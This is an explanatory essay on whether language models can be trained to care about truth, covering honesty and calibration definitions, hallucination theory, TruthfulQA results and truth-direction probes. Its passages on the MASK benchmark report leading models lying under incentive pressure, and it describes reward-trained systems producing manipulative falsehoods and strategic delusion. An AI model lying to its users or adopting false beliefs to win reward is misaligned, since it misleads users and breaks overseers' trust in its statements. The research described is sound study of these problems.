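# Whether AI systems can be trained to care about truth, and how source weighting affects their accuracy

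## What would it mean for an AI system to care about truth?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, and people often ask them factual questions. The models get most of their abilities from text that people wrote, which includes a great deal that is false. Developers then train them further to give answers that judges consider good. A model that gives true answers may do so because something in it aims at truth, or only because its texts and judges were right about that question. The difference hardly matters for easy questions, but it matters a lot when the texts or the judges are wrong.

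### How developers train a language model

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did follow slightly more probable. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. If a web page reads "break a mirror and you will have seven years of bad luck", the model gets a low penalty for giving high probabilities to "bad" and then "luck", whether or not breaking a mirror causes bad luck.

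After pretraining, a model continues text, but it does not necessarily answer questions. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of texts that the developers chose, such as questions paired with the kind of answer they want. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) lists imitation of curated and annotated texts among the ways to make a model more truthful. This method is limited by how well the curators know what is true.

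In reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and each answer is scored. The score comes from a person, a second model that predicts what a person would prefer, or an automatic check of a final number. The training program then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so what the model learns depends on the score. Evans and colleagues contrasted two systems trained this way, one rewarded for clicks on headlines and the other rewarded when human evaluators rate its statements true. They worried that the system rewarded for clicks would end up producing falsehoods optimised to influence readers, perhaps without the developers knowing.

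### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty, calibration, truth-seeking

Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that agree with an answer key. Most published results include it because it is easy to measure. But a score of 90% doesn't show why the answers agree with the key, and it depends on what someone chose to put in the key.

Truthfulness and honesty sound like the same thing and are not. Evans and colleagues separate them by what one compares a statement with, and add a property of beliefs:

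- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system is truthful if it is honest and has no delusions, but honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. A system that believes nothing and never speaks is honest, truthful and free of delusions, so a developer must also want the system to give answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines honesty and truthfulness, and notes that any agent can be honest however little it knows, but that truthfulness may be too much to ask of an agent with limited knowledge.

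Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI, even though honesty is the attainable one. Checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and a developer who wanted to hide a lie could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. They also describe a failure they call strategic delusion. If training rewards honesty and also rewards stating a particular falsehood, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

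Their own example of a misconception, the broken mirror, shows that a system can have some of these properties without the others. A system that picked up the superstition in pretraining and answers that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck is honest but wrong. Suppose another system holds the same belief, but graders marked down anything that sounded superstitious, so it answers that breaking a mirror doesn't bring bad luck. Its answer is true, but it doesn't believe it. A system can also be right and honest by luck, if it adopts whichever answer is most common in its texts and most of those texts debunk the superstition. If most of them had repeated the superstition, it would have given the opposite answer just as firmly.

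Evans and colleagues write that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. That seems right, since it would be very odd for a system to hold false beliefs and still state the truth every time. But a true answer to one question, or a good score on a short test, does not guarantee that a system is honest.

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its number of answers. A model that claims 90% confidence on every question and gets 60% right has an error of 0.30. If the model then learns enough facts to get 90% right while still claiming 90% on every question, the error drops to zero, but the model is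 no better at identifying which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

In tests of small models, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards this nearly fixed level of confidence, not because they hedged more. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that even when a model's internal probabilities match its accuracy perfectly, the text it gives the reader can still be entirely unhedged.

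Truth-seeking is the disposition to look for evidence and revise one's beliefs in light of it. The essay *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, which came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot in 1543, trained largely on church texts. A user asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. A dishonest chatbot works out that he probably is, but answers no because it guesses that the user is a clergyman who will be angry. An honest chatbot that does not seek truth answers no because the idea contradicts the Pope and it therefore believes the idea is false. A truth-seeking chatbot does better because it weighs its sources differently. It judges astronomical observation more reliable than the Pope, and answers that the idea might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

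The essay acknowledges a gap in the definition. No system should challenge its beliefs on every occasion, and adding "when the change is towards the truth" still leaves "truth" to be defined. The essay therefore lists seven things that truth-seeking is not, including parroting common wisdom and confirmation bias. Some of these can be measured. If an observer can predict from a model's starting opinion alone which way its reasoning will shift that opinion, the reasoning is not responding properly to evidence, because the direction of a correct update cannot be predicted beforehand.

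Writers use all these words inconsistently, so a reader has to check what each writer measured. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines "truthful" as sincerely asserting only what one believes, which is honesty in the sense above. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses "honesty" to mean confidence that equals expected accuracy, which is calibration. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) criticize developers for presenting gains in accuracy as gains in honesty, which makes a model seem more honest when it merely knows more.

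### What "care" can mean

One can ask what it would mean for an AI system to care about truth without deciding whether it has a mind. Researchers already attribute beliefs to AI systems in this way. Evans and colleagues would ascribe to a system the beliefs that predict what it does in situations where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. Ren and colleagues count a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief if its answers to related questions are consistent with it.

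"Care" can have a similarly modest meaning. In a footnote, Evans and colleagues define an AI lie without referring to intentions. They consider many nearby versions of the world, in which the facts differ or the speaker had learned different things. A falsehood is a lie if, across those versions, the speaker's statement varies with what benefits the speaker and hardly at all with the facts. The reverse describes a system that cares about truth. Such a system has a stable disposition to make statements that vary with the facts, as far as its evidence allows, and that don't change when only the benefit, the popularity of an answer or the judge's mood changes.

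At least one developer, Anthropic, says it wants its AI system to care about truth. In a document that it says plays a crucial role in training Claude, Anthropic describes honesty as partly the practice of "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself", and asks for confidence that follows the evidence even where official bodies disagree. Anthropic also says that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the document, so the document is good evidence of Anthropic's aims but not of whether it has achieved them.

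Caring about truth may not be a single disposition. When *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* trained models on one measure of truth-seeking and evaluated them on others, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Across different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), accuracy at forecasting events did not correlate with accuracy at reviewing academic papers. The paper describes the study as stage-setting rather than conclusive, and some of its measures are rough. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model that seeks truth in one respect will do so in another.

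An ordinary accuracy test cannot settle whether a system has such a disposition. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 factual questions, the most common answer in the training texts is true for 960 questions and a misconception for the other 40. A system that always gives the most common answer scores 960. A second system tracks truth but has gaps in its knowledge, and it gets 95% of each kind of question right (912 of the 960 and 38 of the 40), for a total of 950. The first system scores higher even though it only imitates its training texts. Only the 40 questions clearly separate the two systems, because the first gets none of them right and the second gets 38, but the overall scores of 96% and 95% don't show this difference.

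One could object that tracking truth is also a statistical regularity, so there is no contrast between a regularity and a value. That is right on the definition above, where a value is a certain regularity in behaviour. But it still matters which regularity a system follows, and asking more ordinary questions will not show this, because several candidate regularities would produce the same answers.

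### Four tests

Telling the candidates apart requires cases where truth is separated from the things that usually accompany it. The four that matter most are how often a claim is repeated, whether people approve of it, whether making it brings an advantage, and whether a false claim could be caught.

When a misconception is common, the truth differs from what people often say. The benchmark TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite such errors. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 22.4% on the multiple-choice form. Random guessing would give roughly 26%, so the model chose false options more often than chance would predict. Ren and colleagues recount that in early work larger models did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated misconceptions more often, and that still larger models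 then reversed the trend. The later models are more accurate, but people also write debunkings, and a model that has absorbed enough of them can pass by repeating what people say most often. The test is therefore most demanding where the error is still the common view.

Another test of whether a system cares about truth is what it does when its grader is wrong and it has grounds to know that. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that people who write standards for truthful AI want truth but can only require credibility, meaning whatever the certifying process accepts. The most efficient way to meet the standard is then to become credible. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. For example, the automated judge in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* scored answers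 to hard conceptual questions, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.595. That is respectable for such material, but it is unclear whether the correlation would hold once a model was trained against the judge.

Instructions and incentives can also favour a falsehood, and Ren and colleagues tested directly whether models lie under such pressure. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a verifiable fact. They asked a model about the fact several times in neutral terms to establish its belief, then put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the belief, but did not count evasions. Among the ten leading models whose rates they list, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60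 with honesty. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the results show that a model can be more accurate without being more honest.

The rates of lying depend on what counts as an assertion. Some of the scenarios ask for text aimed at other people, and Anthropic does not regard a persuasive essay written at a user's request as a lie, since the user and the model both know that it does not express the model's own view. It judges such requests by their potential harm instead. By that standard, some of the recorded lies would not count as lies, though those that a model tells directly to its user still would.

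The hardest test concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. Evans and colleagues compare future human evaluators to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The tests on frequency, approval and advantage all need somebody who knows the right answer, or at least what the model believes, and both may be unknown. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that when developers cannot interpret a system, they cannot see its beliefs, so a training objective cannot depend directly on those beliefs.

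Evaluators can only watch the system where checking is possible and judge whether the same disposition would operate elsewhere. That judgement depends on how the system came to pass the checks. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, an account of training models towards better conduct, advises against training directly on the situations that an evaluation uses. Anthropic preferred training material that looked very different from the evaluation, because an improvement then gives more reason to expect good behaviour in situations that neither covered. Similarly, once developers have trained a model on the 40 awkward questions about misconceptions, a perfect score on them gives about as much evidence that it cares about truth as a perfect score on the other 960.

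## Does learning to predict text favour true statements?

The pretraining penalty depends only on which token came next, so a model minimises its total penalty by assigning each continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs.

Suppose that a share *q* of the documents continue a certain passage with answer A, and the rest continue it with answer B. A model that gives A the probability *p* pays an average penalty of

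−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

Researchers call this average the cross-entropy loss, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. If 70% of documents say that a broken mirror brings bad luck and 30% say that nothing happens, a model that gives the superstition a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 3.23. Training therefore strongly favours the first model, although the second is right. If the percentages were reversed, training would favour the true answer. A developer can change *q* in this way by giving some documents more weight.

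A model's prediction depends on how often a statement appears in a particular context. The superstition probably follows a question about mirrors more often on a page of folklore than in an encyclopaedia, and a model that predicts well learns both rates. It can therefore give the false answer when the prompt resembles the folklore page, even if it has learned the true one.

This argument settles what an ideal predictor does with questions that its training texts answer many times. It applies much less to a model of limited size answering a new question. Such a model might favour true statements because they are consistent with one another. For example, one procedure for multiplication gives every correct product, but a model has to memorise unrelated errors one by one, so it might learn the procedure and forget most of the errors.

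### Facts that appear only once

Frequency matching can make a model hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, even when every training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday.

The theorem applies to calibrated models, which here means roughly that the probability of a model producing a claim matches how often that claim occurs in the text. This sense of "calibrated" has nothing to do with the confidence that a model states.

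Suppose a million documents each report one true fact about somebody's lunch, and 400,000 of them report a lunch that no other document mentions. By the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical result, the probability that the next document reports a new fact is close to the share of documents whose fact appears only once. About 40% of further documents would therefore describe new lunches, so a calibrated model must put about 40% of its probability on lunches that its training text never mentioned. The training text doesn't show which of those lunches took place. If there are a million plausible false lunches for every true one, nearly all of that 40% goes to false ones.

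The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false claims ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of documents. For a perfectly calibrated model in the example, the bound is 0.4 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 39% of the model's claims about lunch are false. A model can get below that rate only by departing from the frequencies, and a miscalibration of 0.1 lowers the bound to about 29%. A model that only repeated lunches from its training text would never state a falsehood, but it would predict terribly because it would give zero probability to 40% of new documents. Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose rate of false claims is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so nobody can prove a much stronger bound in general.

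Choosing better sources would not help in this example, because the sources are already perfect. But the proof is narrower than the "must" in the title implies. It assumes that no unseen claim is much more likely than the others, and it covers only text that a model produces without a prompt. It doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that many documents repeat. For instance, models have often invented books and articles, though most real titles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models lack the capacity to store them all.

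*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why a pretrained model is likely to be close to calibrated. If scaling all of the model's higher probabilities up or down by a common factor would lower its loss, training has not finished, because a model can learn such a simple adjustment. The paper also stresses that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Further training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know, provided that its graders don't penalise that answer.

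### Misconceptions that people repeat

Real training text contains many popular errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They expected larger models to do worse on these questions. A larger model makes fewer errors that come from learning its text poorly, but it should also reproduce popular errors more faithfully.

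The results matched this expectation. The share of true answers fell as model size increased across four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 37.0% for the smallest to 31.9%, 23.6% and then 20.4% for the largest. The smallest had 350 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the largest had 175 billion. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest version's was that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best result was 58%, from the largest version with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, compared with 94% for a human participant.

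These percentages count "no comment" and irrelevant remarks as true, and the small versions of GPT-3 gave many such answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14.2% for the smallest version to 18.2% for the largest. So much of the decline in true answers with size came from false statements replacing empty answers. The truthful prompt raised the largest version's share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but its share of true and informative answers only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

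That explanation is incomplete, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow evasive answers. No model did significantly better than chance on that version. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those questions, so the form of the questions doesn't explain the decline. The selection of questions doesn't fully explain it either. Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowers that model's score, but GPT-Neo/J, a separate line of models that they hadn't filtered the questions against, showed a similar decline.

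The decline has not lasted. Lin and colleagues reported in an appendix that, among the largest versions of several newer models, scores improved with size. Developers had fine-tuned some of these models or pretrained them on more carefully filtered text. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* later reported that scores now seem to rise with size even for base models. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so training after pretraining accounts for much of the progress.

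*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared 14 families of models and found that reasoning and TruthfulQA scores move in opposite directions among small models but rise together among larger ones. The size at which this changes ranges from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. For GPT-Neo it is 1.3 billion, yet the 6-billion-parameter model was the least truthful of the GPT-Neo/J line in the original TruthfulQA tests, so the exact sizes may not be reliable. The gains from size can also be small. In *DHI* (2026), which promotes its own method of reducing falsehoods, the average baseline score rose only from 40.1 to 42.2 between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

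The reversal may mean that predicting text starts to favour truth once a model is large enough, but frequency matching can also explain it, since a larger model distinguishes contexts more finely and may be better at recognising where a debunking usually follows. The questions have also been public since 2021, so later training texts may contain them along with their answers. The benchmark's creators also found that a model may be able to spot the right answer in the multiple-choice version because it is the odd one out. They now recommend a version with two options, but nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old one, so the flaw may not have helped models much.

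### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Truth and frequency are hard to separate in web text. Researchers can separate them by writing the training text themselves and making right and wrong answers equally common. Krestnikov (2026) did this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* with 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Krestnikov has withdrawn the central argument of its first version.

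In one set of texts the errors are random, so a derivation might state that 6x + 15 − 4x equals 2x + 11. In another, a single false rule produces all the errors for a given type of problem. For example, every expansion of a(b + c) comes out as ab + c. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each set and measured how much probability they gave to the right solution:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + the sum of P over every error that the generator could have made]

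A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, because half of the solutions to each problem are correct. This holds however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Share for the right answer, random errors | Pairwise accuracy, random errors | Share for the right answer, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
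| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right answer, nine points more than frequency matching would. With a second set of texts, from a different generator, a model of the same size assigned it 59.4%. The smaller models gave the right answer low shares because they also assigned probability to strings that never occurred in their texts, so those shares are not evidence that they favour false statements. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on similar problems without any errors, it assigned only 64.1% to the right answer, compared with 99.7% for a model with 86 million.

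When the false solutions followed one consistent rule, the correct solutions had no advantage at any model size. Models gave the correct solution more probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of problems. These shares are slightly below half because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models give shorter strings more probability. When both solutions were the same length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%.

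The table also shows why the usual pairwise test exaggerates a model's preference for truth. The test compares the right solution with a single wrong one and counts how often the model gives the right one a higher probability. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but not which error goes with this problem. It gives 50% to the right answer and about 4% to each error, so it passes every pairwise comparison despite having no preference for truth. In the largest model, pairwise accuracy was 37 points above chance, while the real excess was nine points.

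This mistake undermined Krestnikov's original argument that models favour truth because a correct theory describes the data more compactly than a jumble of errors. The main evidence was that pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules, chosen at random for each problem, replaced one. But the right answer's share of the probability hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%). Accuracy rose because two false answers now split the probability that one had held. In another experiment, Krestnikov made a false rule longer by having it store more constants, which also failed to raise the right answer's share. Krestnikov now presents compression as an interpretation that the experiments have not confirmed, though it remains in the paper's title.

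Results from the paper's larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, suggest that the right answer's share depends on whether a model can predict the error. The share was 54.5% to 56.8% when the errors were random and 49.3% to 50.7% when one false rule produced them. When Krestnikov let one visible digit of the problem determine which error the text contained, a pattern that a model can learn, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%.

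These models did not necessarily come to prefer the false system. Compared only with the particular error that the texts used, the right answer still got 65.1% at 474 million parameters. The models may just have been less sure of the arithmetic, but nobody can check because Krestnikov deleted them after saving only the ratios of probabilities. The result on consistent errors also has an exception. Against a false rule that changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct, the right answer got 55.6% at 86 million parameters. The paper does not explain this exception.

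Scattered errors do less harm than consistent ones, even to a model that only matches frequencies. If 80% of the answers to a question are wrong but are split evenly among ten different errors, each error makes up 8% of the answers and the truth makes up 20%, so a model that gives its most probable answer will be right. By contrast, when a single false rule supplied 60% of the answers in Krestnikov's experiments, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. When it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%. Popular misconceptions are consistent in this way. For example, nearly everyone who repeats the superstition about breaking a mirror says it brings seven years of bad luck.

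One might object that real misconceptions are never perfectly consistent. A false claim about medicine or history conflicts with many true ones, and a model trained on a wide range of text could detect the conflict, whereas a false rule of algebra in a closed set of exercises conflicts only with the correct solutions. Krestnikov tried to go beyond mathematics by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not filter out the substitution. But the result does not answer the objection, because a substitution made everywhere keeps the altered paragraphs consistent with one another. The paper leaves open what happens when real bodies of knowledge compete.

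### What is true and what sounds true

A model trained on ordinary text might learn a general distinction between true and false claims that also covers cases where the truth is surprising. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tested for this partway through pretraining. They used the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

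The test first shows the model a list of obviously true or false claims with the labels "True" and "False". One of the false claims is that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then has to label a claim whose truth doesn't match how plausible it sounds. This claim comes from either a set of 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or a set of 277 common misconceptions. A model that goes by what sounds true does well on the examples but badly on the test claims.

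At some checkpoints the models distinguished truth from plausibility, but at later ones they went back to favouring plausibility, then recovered. The paper plots these results without giving figures. It does give figures for a related test, in which the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on until the last sum breaks the pattern. The larger OLMo3 model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

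Wen and colleagues ran several checks to rule out noise as the cause of these swings. The same checkpoints performed steadily on ten common datasets. The swings remained when they measured probabilities instead of counting right answers, and a single further step of training hardly changed the model's behaviour. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings on the sums but did not remove them. A second family of models, Apertus, was also unstable on the truth test. The researchers' explanation is that general and shallow ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the latest training data may determine which one the model uses. They tested this only on the sums, where they could make the larger model answer consistently in either way by choosing its training data.

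If the result holds up, a low and steadily falling prediction loss does not guarantee a steady ability to tell true claims from false ones, even after trillions of tokens. But Wen and colleagues describe their tests, including the truth test, as toys. Base models with no training in answering questions had to give one-word labels, and a checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did poorly on another. The examples also fit labelling by plausibility as well as they fit labelling by truth, since every true claim in them also sounds true. A checkpoint that fails may therefore have the right answer stored but label claims by plausibility instead.

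## Do language models represent truth, or only what people tend to say?

Some philosophers argue that a language model has no regard for truth, even when its answers are right. They call its output "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for the talk of people who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who have to keep track of the truth to hide it. If a chatbot has no intentions, it doesn't intend to state truths. If it has something like intentions, they come from its developers' design, which is to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. Either way, they conclude, it is indifferent to truth. Its answers may still be true more often than chance, because people's sentences are, and a convincing imitation of them will be too.

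The argument that chatbots bullshit because they have no intentions would seem to apply to rocks too. Its defenders reply that a chatbot, unlike a rock, produces what look like statements. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, objects that a thing without a mind doesn't say anything, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says, just as wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that can apply to a mindless machine, on which a system bullshits if it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a claim that it has not first assessed for truth or falsity. Language models can bullshit under this definition, but they don't necessarily do so.

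Fisher's example is a prompt about John Major, a former British prime minister, falling into a pond. ChatGPT at first responded with a detailed story about photographers and a good-natured smile. Given the same prompt a month later, in November 2023, it responded that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher had the impression that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. It may instead have learned to respond skeptically to odd stories about politicians, and the answers alone don't show which happened.

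Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting text well, but it doesn't dictate what the model computes to make its predictions. The training objective alone therefore doesn't show that models represent only what people tend to say. If registering whether a statement is true improves prediction, a model may learn to do so, even if its developers didn't intend it. Researchers have looked inside models for a signal that tracks truth.

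### How a linear probe works

As a model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property, such as truth, from these numbers. To train a linear probe, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations **x** at one place, such as the full stop in a middle layer.
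3. Find weights **θ** and a constant *b* for which *p* = σ(**θ**·**x** + *b*) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Test the probe on statements that it was not trained on, preferably about another subject.

Training the probe doesn't change the model. The probe only multiplies and adds, so it can't compute which country Beijing is in. If it succeeds on new statements, the model's activations must already contain something that correlates with truth. The weights **θ** define a direction in activation space, and researchers often call this a truth direction.

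A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier probes failed on statements containing the word "not", as Marks and Tegmark (2023) recount in *The Geometry of Truth*. One possible reason is that a probe picks up how closely two names are associated. Because "Beijing" goes with "China", such a probe would correctly label "Beijing is in China" as true, but would also label "Beijing is not in China" as true.

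Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to help separate truth from what people tend to say. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, then added negated or reversed versions. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, a 2023 model family. In the two larger models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. Comparing numbers doesn't help with translating Spanish, so the two kinds of statement must share some feature in the activations.

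That feature is not simply how probable the wording is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. Among the negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability correlated at −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and those probes did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones on datasets like this one.

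They then tested whether the model uses the direction. They showed it a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one, and shifted the activations for the new statement along **θ** to see whether the label changed. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. The best direction for the 13-billion-parameter model was the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones, taken from the statements about cities and their negations. It scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Standard logistic regression on the same statements produced probes that classified about as well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52, which shows that a probe can be accurate without finding what the model relies on.

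The direction for likely text separated true statements from false ones poorly, but it still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the intervention test. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements they used. If so, the intervention is weaker evidence than the classification results about whether the model distinguishes truth from likely wording.

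### Finding truth without labels

A probe trained on labels also learns the labelers' errors. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both.

They call the method contrast-consistent search. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions. The obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No", so the method subtracts the average of each set from its members. It then looks for a linear probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability *p*⁺ and the "No" version a probability *p*⁻ with the smallest average loss over all the questions:

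loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets that condition, so the second term penalises a probe unless it gives one of the versions a probability near zero. A probe that outputs 0.5 twice has a loss of 0 + 0.25, one that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, and one that outputs 1 and 0 has a loss of 0.

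A probe has no loss whether it outputs 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones or the reverse, so the method sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both options on each test set and kept the better score, though they also describe a way to identify the true group without labels in principle.

The method got 71.2% of answers right on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Results varied widely between models, with a gain of almost 13 points for T5 and a loss of two points for RoBERTa. Some datasets had little to do with facts about the world, since they asked whether a film review was positive or what topic a news story belonged to.

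Another experiment by Burns and colleagues is more directly relevant to indifference to truth. They put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the models to continue the pattern. Most models ignored the wrong answers, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA didn't fall, going from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the information needed for a right answer was still in the activations when the model gave a wrong one.

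The method's weakness is that its loss doesn't measure whether the probe's answers are true. Suppose that a model's activations also record what a certain political party would say about each claim. The party accepts a claim when it rejects the negation, so a probe that tracks the party's opinion can also have a loss of zero. So can a probe that tracks popular belief. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raises this kind of objection, that an unsupervised method may find some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) locates the problem in the subtraction step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and the method then takes the next most prominent one, which is only assumed to be knowledge.

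### Truth, consensus or a reliable speaker

A "truth direction" could represent at least three things: whether a statement is true, whether most people believe it, or whether a reliable speaker would say it. For "Beijing is in China", the answer to all three is yes. For "breaking a mirror brings bad luck", the answers differ if most people believe it, because it is false and a reliable speaker would deny it. Reliable speakers can also be wrong. Most of those who seemed reliable to the imaginary chatbot of 1543 would have denied that the Earth moves.

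Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments can't separate truth from common belief, because they used only uncontroversial statements. Adding "not" to a statement helps separate truth from likely wording, but not from common belief, since anyone who believes that Paris is in France also disbelieves that it isn't. The unstable results on surprising truths during pretraining are another reason for caution about concluding that language models represent truth.

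Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models can represent something close to a reliable speaker. Many people and organisations wrote the text that a model learns from, and none of them is right about everything. But those who tend to be right may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can use these features to learn a persona, meaning a kind of speaker with typical habits and reliability. It then infers the persona from the prompt and continues as such a speaker would.

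If this is right, a probe should be able to predict whether an answer will be true before the model has written any of it. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, with questions from TruthfulQA. A probe that read only the question predicted the truthfulness of the answer with an F1 score of about 65%, better than random guessing. (F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) They think the probe probably picked up on the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

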